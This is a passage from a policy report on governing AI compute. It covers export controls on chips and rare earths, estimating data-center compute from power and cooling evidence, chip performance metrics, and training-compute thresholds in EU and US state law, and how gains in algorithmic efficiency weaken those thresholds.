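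A day before its suspension of the expanded end-user controls was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China extended its own pause on new rare earth controls to the same day (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate Chinese pause, on restrictions on critical minerals bound for the United States, runs until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). China's licensing requirements for the first seven rare earths stayed in force throughout. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

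The episode weakened US controls on advanced AI chips less than controls on other goods. The licence requirement for these chips already depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, so most Chinese subsidiaries need a licence with or without the Affiliates Rule. The gap matters more for goods without such a test. China's use of magnets as leverage also affected industries well beyond AI, because makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need the same magnets. A government that uses chips as leverage may therefore face its strongest domestic opposition from industries outside AI. Rules on its own labs carry much less of this risk.

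China's position has a weakness too, because other countries could build their own refineries if they were willing to pay for them. Akimitsu compared countries' shares of mineral reserves, production and refining, and found that refining was the most concentrated stage in every case where reserve figures exist. Gallium is not scarce, since refiners extract traces of it from aluminium ore. Every Chinese restriction gives other countries another reason to build refineries.

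### Does using the leverage destroy it?

The same reasoning applies to American controls. Farrell and Newman warn that the more a state exploits its position, the more its targets will try to insulate themselves or build alternatives. They cite the ban on ZTE, which appears to have prompted the Chinese government to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. They see a greater danger in losing allies, who control hubs of their own or could build them. For AI chips, those allies are the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Companies there can avoid the de minimis rule by using fewer American parts, and the foreign direct product rule by replacing American machines and software.

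Defenders of the controls can reply that substitutes are slow to build and that this delay is the goal. Eight years after the ZTE ban, China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, still has no EUV machine. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as 20% of its chips may work. SMIC can make small amounts of near-frontier chips this way because its customers, above all Huawei, accept the cost. A government also gains nothing by preserving leverage it never uses.

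This reply holds for controls that stay in place long enough to impose the delay, but it is much weaker for threats and for controls that are soon reversed. Washington lifted the ZTE ban within months, so China was warned but kept its access to the chips. The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before its suspension, long enough for every Chinese company with a listed parent to see that it should find other suppliers.

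## Detectability: data centers, power demand and grid connections

A government can demand records from a cloud company or lab under its authority. If it lacks that authority or doubts the records, it has to rely on outside evidence, which for AI is mostly electricity use and heat. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveys more than 500 systems, the leading ones of which hold over 100,000 chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a large site needs extensive cooling equipment as well as a large power supply, and much of both is usually outdoors.

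### From megawatts to chips

Only part of a data center's electricity reaches its AI chips. Cooling, power conversion and lighting take some. The rest, known as IT power, feeds servers that contain ordinary processors, memory and networking gear besides the AI chips. To get from a site's power to a number of chips, an outsider has to strip out both overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group sizes up the largest AI data centers, does this with two ratios:

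Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.74

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. The 1.74 covers everything in the server halls other than the AI chips, and comes from the design of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 B200 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 1,200 watts.

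For a hyperscaler's site that can draw one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), the calculation runs like this:

1. Dividing 1,000 MW by 1.2 leaves 833 MW of IT power.
2. Each chip, with its share of the equipment around it, needs 1,200 × 1.74 watts, or about 2,090.
3. Dividing 833 MW by 2,090 watts gives about 400,000 chips.
4. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the site holds about one million H100-equivalents.

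In principle, that is enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in less than a day.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for this site would mean roughly 285,000 to 560,000 chips. Not knowing which chips are inside can cause a larger error. If the same 833 MW fed older H100s, which use 700 watts each, the site would have about 680,000 chips but a third less computing power. If it fed Huawei's chips at the rate Epoch AI estimates for a Chinese site, it would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider who measured the power perfectly could still be wrong about the compute by a factor of 2.5.

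To narrow this down, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before a building opened, so its estimate for a given site carries over the uncertainty in its chip sales estimates.

### Cooling towers, generators and permits

Analysts can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful of these for measurement, because the size of the cooling system depends on how much heat the servers produce. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.

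One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

The researchers have been able to check the model against a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it came very close in both. Elsewhere they compared it with other evidence, such as a known number of chips, and its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, they had tuned the model on those reference values, so it will probably do somewhat worse at new sites. It can also be far off if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts,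 which was implausible for a building of that size.

Paper records fill some of the gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity used to be a fair guide to peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than they need to run at full power. Gas turbines need permits too, and Epoch AI combined these with land-use maps and images of the cooling equipment to estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 MW, according to TechSpot. Tax agreements and company statements also help. Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and few companies can raise that much without telling lenders or shareholders what it is for.

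The best estimates rest on several independent kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six figures for each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Other analysts can interpret similar evidence differently. Epoch AI found that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, but the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, as Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes.

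Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the group has mostly looked for big sites in the United States and many smaller ones never make the news. While looking for part of Prometheus, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park by accident. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could presumably find many more sites.

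### Huawei's data center at Horinger

These methods can work even in China, where few permits are online. Huawei began clearing land in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and its first AI building there was running by June 2025, so anyone watching had about twenty months' notice.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have far fewer cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that they probably do not house powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. The other two zones have four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

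To estimate how much of this was in use, Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, assumes that about 76% of the server racks are full, the reported figure for the surrounding district. Three of the four buildings, which account for 170 MW, also showed signs of activity, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or the colored ghosts that appear around a fan if it is turning when the satellite takes its picture.

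Nothing in the images identifies the chips, so the researchers worked from their own estimates of Huawei's sales. Assuming that chips went into service four months after sale, they estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

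Even at the top of this wide range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. The comparison is less certain for China as a whole, because it assumes that nobody has missed a much larger Chinese site. Epoch AI searched the country's main data-center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Export controls on chips also make Chinese compute easier to detect, because less efficient chips need more power supply and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Cottier and Bye attribute the lower efficiency of Huawei's chips to those controls. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.2 calculated from the figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (237 MW for 199,000 H100-equivalents).

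### Connection requests and electricity statistics

The local utility often learns of a planned large data center long before satellites could detect construction, because the developer usually has to request a grid connection. The request includes the location and the number of megawatts needed. Some of this information becomes public. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, published new load announcements in 2024, and many of them were for large data centers. A utility that needs a new power plant or transmission line to serve a customer must generally justify the cost to a regulator.

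The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expected all data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook* raised that forecast to about 1,000 terawatt-hours in November 2026, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

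A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, almost 2% of what all data centers used in 2025. The local grid operator could hardly overlook a customer that large. Global and national totals are too coarse to pick out a single site, and the IEA has asked technology companies for more systematic disclosure. Meanwhile, its own tracking, which also uses satellites, shows that the capacity of "AI factories", data centers built specifically for advanced AI, more than tripled in 18 months.

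The grid has become a bottleneck. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, although that figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports years-long delays for grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and new transmission lines. Long queues give regulators early notice of what developers hope to build.

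It also means many false alarms. A developer who doesn't know which utility will answer first has good reason to apply to several and build only once. Even for real projects, companies often request a bigger connection than they initially need. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would together need more power than the whole market's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *World Energy Outlook*, though nobody expects all of them to be built. A shorter list of 93 large AI factories, in Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), still adds up to about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. The queue is therefore most useful for choosing which sites to check by satellite.

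Lawmakers have started to require large electricity customers to disclose more. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, requires customers requesting 75 MW or more to describe their on-site backup generators and tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. Disclosing similar requests should remove some duplicates, but not those of a developer who is comparing Texas with Ohio. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use every year, but exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. Both rules are meant to help with grid planning and energy efficiency, and neither requires operators to disclose whether they train AI models.

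### Sites that power demand can miss

A data center with its own gas turbines can do without a grid connection, at least for a while. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers do not want to wait for the grid. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building when the agency checked by satellite. Turbines can still be detected, for example through their air permits, and they are easy to photograph. But their capacity is a poorer guide to demand than a grid connection, because a site that relies on turbines needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, so a gigawatt of turbines may serve from about 590 to 770 MW of load.

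Ordinary data centers can also be mistaken for AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to uses other than AI. They conclude that monitoring power alone would lead inspectors to hundreds or thousands of irrelevant buildings, some of them running classified government networks. At large sites, cooling density can distinguish the two, as it did at Horinger. The difference is growing. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027.

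Small clusters are much harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. At that rate, clusters of different sizes compare with existing thresholds as follows.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 MW | Twice the EU's reporting threshold |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | Some 5,500 American homes |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | Enough chips to train GPT-4 in eleven weeks |
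| 62,500 | 75 MW | Texas's disclosure threshold |
| 83,000 | 100 MW | Size below which Epoch AI expects to miss many sites |

A cluster of several hundred chips draws about a megawatt and would fit unnoticed in an office park or existing server hall. A cluster big enough to train a model like GPT-4 would too, as long as it stayed out of the EU's reporting system. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity in 2023, and a state could also use military power sources such as naval reactors.

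Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* stresses how hard it is to conceal the massive chillers that a large site needs, while Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could easily disguise the extra cooling at a small one. Size explains most of the difference, but Amazon's standard data centers give some evidence that cooling can be hidden at larger sites too. They can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon was not trying to hide anything. Epoch AI thinks this design will become less viable as servers get denser.

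A fixed amount of compute also becomes easier to hide over time. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need about a tenth of the electricity after five years. The record for the largest single site, however, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power demand therefore remains a useful way to spot the leading developers, but becomes less useful for spotting someone who only wants to reach a fixed level of capability. Developers who can split one training run across several sites would be even harder to detect.

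### What electricity does not show

A building's power demand does not show who is using its chips, and at rented sites the division among tenants is often secret. Epoch AI labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site "speculative". It lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the company's first big site in Tennessee, and Anthropic as its user, but no photograph of the site would have shown that a rival lab was running its models there. Cloud companies know their tenants, which is one reason customer checks are more useful than satellites for identifying who uses a site.

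Power use is also weak evidence of whether a site is training a model or running one. Researchers have successfully classified workloads from measurements such as chips' power draw and network traffic, but nobody in those experiments was trying to deceive them. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training keeps the hardware 40% busy on average and inference 20%. An operator could disguise the training by slowing it to 20%, but it would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips. A private company would probably find that too expensive, but a state set on breaking an agreement might not.

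To make deception harder, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can record how approved workloads behave on that particular system. Later activity that didn't match a recorded pattern would prompt a closer look. They think this could work within two years, though the inspectors would learn sensitive secrets. Most of the information would then come from inside the data center.

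Like a FLOP count, a reading of the electricity meter also gives no indication of whether the resulting model is safe.

### Factories, sold chips and training runs

Chip factories (fabs) are easier to watch than data centers. Fewer than twenty fabs can make the relevant chips, and their equipment suppliers know where the machines went. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend that states track chips from the fab onward to verify an international agreement, and search for secret data centers as a supplement. They think watching data centers may be enough to enforce a country's rules on its own companies.

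A chip is much harder to follow once it has left the fab and changed hands, because it is small, looks like other server hardware and can be resold. Barnett judges new production "considerably easier" to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips may have no invoices or shipping documents for investigators to use, so outsiders have to estimate their number from trade data. Most AI computing power is still in a relatively small number of large data centers, which helps with tracking, but Barnett expects chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene. Gaps in the records are also permanent in practice, so a government that starts counting at the fab in 2027 will still not know where all the chips sold before then have gone.

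Training runs are the least visible of all. Outsiders can see a lab's offices and perhaps the data centers it rents, but not which of the thousands of jobs running there is the next frontier model. To find out, they depend on the lab or on employees who are willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, because they can help check almost any claim about a developer's activities. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if many of them vanished into a secret government project. This clue will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

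## Quantifiability: counting chips and computation

A legal rule needs a number that a company can work out in advance and an official can check. A site's electricity use gives only a rough idea of how much computing it can do. Export controls instead use a chip's calculating speed, and laws on AI developers use the number of operations that went into training a model. Officials can check a chip's speed much more easily than a training run's total.

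### The speed of a chip

The American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chipmakers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for this.

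An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest chip controls begin. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length and the chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

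Companies had complained that the 2022 version of the US export controls allowed several ways of calculating a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires them to use the theoretical peak speed, at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, and ignores gains from skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 with zeros skipped, and using that figure would have doubled the chip's TPP.

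Regulators can also add up TPP across chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centers with a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s. The American order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold for large clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second without adjusting for bit length, so about 100,000 H100s would reach it using 16-bit numbers but only 50,000 using 8-bit ones.

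Chip specifications are public, and anyone with a chip can test it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter seeking the more lenient review for sales to China must have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment. The laboratory picks the samples, checks their total processing performance (TPP) and memory speed, and must have no financial interest in the sale.

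### Chips built to fit under the limit

Chip designers can also see exactly what to change to avoid a precise limit. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower link but the same TPP. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

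| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Slower links make it harder to split a training run across many chips, but engineers can partly compensate by having the chips exchange less data. A year later BIS concluded that some chips outside its limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had banned. It dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

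TPP alone would have left another gap, because a buyer could replace one banned chip with several smaller legal ones. BIS closed it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. If a designer split an 810-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600, far below the main limit, but its density would still be about 5.93, so all three would remain controlled. Only silicon made with advanced transistors counts towards the area, which stops a designer from lowering the density by adding older circuitry.

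Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also stayed under these limits. Its TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower-tier tests begins. It used as much silicon as an H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other test begins. To meet the density limit, Nvidia had to use a full-sized piece of silicon for a chip with about 15% of an H100's TPP.

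But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. A model rereads its weights from memory for each word or part of a word it generates, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was good for running large models, though poor for training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

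BIS then included memory speed in its January 2026 policy, which lets officials consider sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, one of the two examples BIS gives, has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time BIS seems to have set the limit to fit an existing chip. The policy also makes it harder to design new chips to fit, because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it and requires exporters to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, a cap that works only because chips are easy to count.

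### Operations in a training run

The compute used to train a model is usually estimated from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 30% for 78 days, or 6.74 million seconds, would perform:

50,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 × (6.74 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

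The same cluster would pass 10²³ FLOP in under two hours and 10²⁵ in just under eight days.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model itself. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the network does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights, so training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, examines both approaches and warns that complex architectures make the calculation harder.

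DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to allow both estimates. It reported 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which at 30% utilisation comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second method gives a similar 3.3 × 10²⁴, based on 14.8 trillion tokens of training data and the 37 billion weights, out of 671 billion, that V3 uses for any one token. An outsider who didn't know about the 37 billion would have got 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. The hardware estimate also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, and applying the same 30% to the chip's 8-bit speed would double the answer.

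### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it indicates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose model, if it can generate language, images or video | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
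| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Duty to report | Revoked January 2025 |

The 10²³ threshold comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), while the 10²⁵ threshold is in the Act itself. The higher threshold creates only a presumption. The European Commission (2025) notes that it can also designate models itself, and a developer can contest the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and algorithms improve. The Commission can change it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

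California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, also covers developers who have started a training run and intend to pass 10²⁶ operations, so its duties can apply before a run reaches that threshold.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI gives the act the same 10²⁶ definition as California's law. But the amendment replaced the compute test for large developers, who have extra duties, with one copied from California, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.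 Revenue is easier to audit than compute, but it measures the company's size rather than what its models can do.

### What counts towards the total

The laws differ on which computation to include. All of them count the main training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The EU also counts the compute a developer spends generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Including it stops a developer from lowering the count by shifting work to data generation, but a lab may generate far more text than it uses, so the count can exceed the compute that shaped the model.

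Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, poses a similar problem. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the EU counts the large model's compute towards the small one's total. Otherwise a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model it never released, then sell a small copy that fell below every threshold.

Failed runs probably don't count. The EU's test is whether the compute contributed directly to the model's weights, and California's refers to "the original training run". DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours likewise excluded its earlier research and experiments. This makes sense if the law is about one model's abilities, but a government that wants to know how much computing power a lab has should ask for the total.

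Developers calculate their own compute totals. EU guidelines accept any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, according to Mayer Brown (2025), so a developer could honestly report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking such figures or finding undeclared runs. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the machine's firmware can access them. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chip-hours a tenant used, but there is no such outside record for a lab that owns its chips.

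Outside estimates are too loose to settle a close case, because the errors in the hardware formula multiply. If an analyst's figures for the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run were each off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of about 2.7. The true figure behind an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then be anywhere from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Such estimates can still expose a large lie. For example, a claim of 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to believe from a developer that had run 50,000 H100s for months.

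### What has no accepted unit

There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Testers can score a model on particular tasks, such as finding software flaws, but no formula converts those scores into a level of danger, so legislators use training compute as a stand-in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did the same in January 2025, when it created an export classification for model weights, 4E091, defined by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced the rule that contained this classification, and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

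A lab's security is also hard to quantify. An inspector can check whether a lab encrypts its weights or limits how many staff can copy them, but the number of safeguards is a poor measure of security, since a thief needs only one gap. California's law calls for developers to document their protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which a regulator can read and compare with what the lab does.

A cloud customer's purpose cannot be counted. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, and either use could add up to 12 million TPP, so to apply the exemption the data center has to find out what its customer is doing.

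## How algorithmic efficiency and inference weaken controls on compute

Training compute is a useful proxy for danger only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. Every year, developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers usually measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. If matching a given test score takes 10²⁶ FLOP one year and 2 × 10²⁵ the next, efficiency has risen fivefold.

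Most algorithmic progress so far has come from a few big changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Progress therefore comes in jumps, and an average rate is a poor forecast for any single year.

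### Estimating the yearly fall

Labs usually improve their methods and add chips at the same time, so a better model does not reveal which of the two made the difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind funded, separated them with a simple formula:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute increases capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms.

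1. The researchers combined 1,324 scores, by 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on it and GPT-5 at 2.65.
2. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three generations of its Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
3. With k fixed, they solved for b in each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.
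4. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. For lack of data, they also assumed that the yearly fall is the same for small and large training runs.

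Other researchers held capability constant in different ways. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how long it takes to halve the compute that a language model needs. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an older estimate for image recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on the price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The highest figure comes from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

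| What stayed fixed | Yearly fall | Cited or estimated in |
|---|---|---|
| An early image-recognition score, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* |
| Language-model performance | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| A score on graduate-level science questions (price) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
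| Combined score on 38 tests | 6× (1–50×) | Ho and colleagues |
| Catching up with an earlier model | 60× | *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* |

Critics of the sixtyfold estimate objected that a few inefficient early models, such as xAI's Grok, drive the result. Its author replied that at capability levels without those models, the fall is still roughly 16- to 26-fold a year, which one critic thought reasonable or slightly high. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation, but a developer who only wants to catch up can use them. The sixfold estimate may therefore be too low for a government worried about the second or tenth developer to reach a dangerous capability. Barnett reports a range of 3 to 60 across studies.

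### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that a certain dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes 50,000 H100s about eleven weeks and draws about 60 MW. If the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, 1,400 H100s could do the equivalent job in the same time two years later, drawing about 1.7 MW. If chips' performance per watt also improves 1.6-fold a year, the newest chips would need only about 0.65 MW, roughly the power used by a few rows of racks in an ordinary server hall.

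Gains in algorithmic efficiency most weaken rules that define a covered model by a fixed number of operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a legislature would have to cut its threshold to a sixth every year to keep catching that capability, and each cut would bring in more university groups and small companies. Yet Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. The two positions conflict only if both thresholds have the same purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced developers has to rise as they spend more, while one meant to catch a particular danger has to fall as efficiency improves.

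### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) cast doubt on whether training-compute thresholds still worked. It had been natural to assume they did, because the leading labs kept spending more on each training run. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning, and public estimates had typically been too high.

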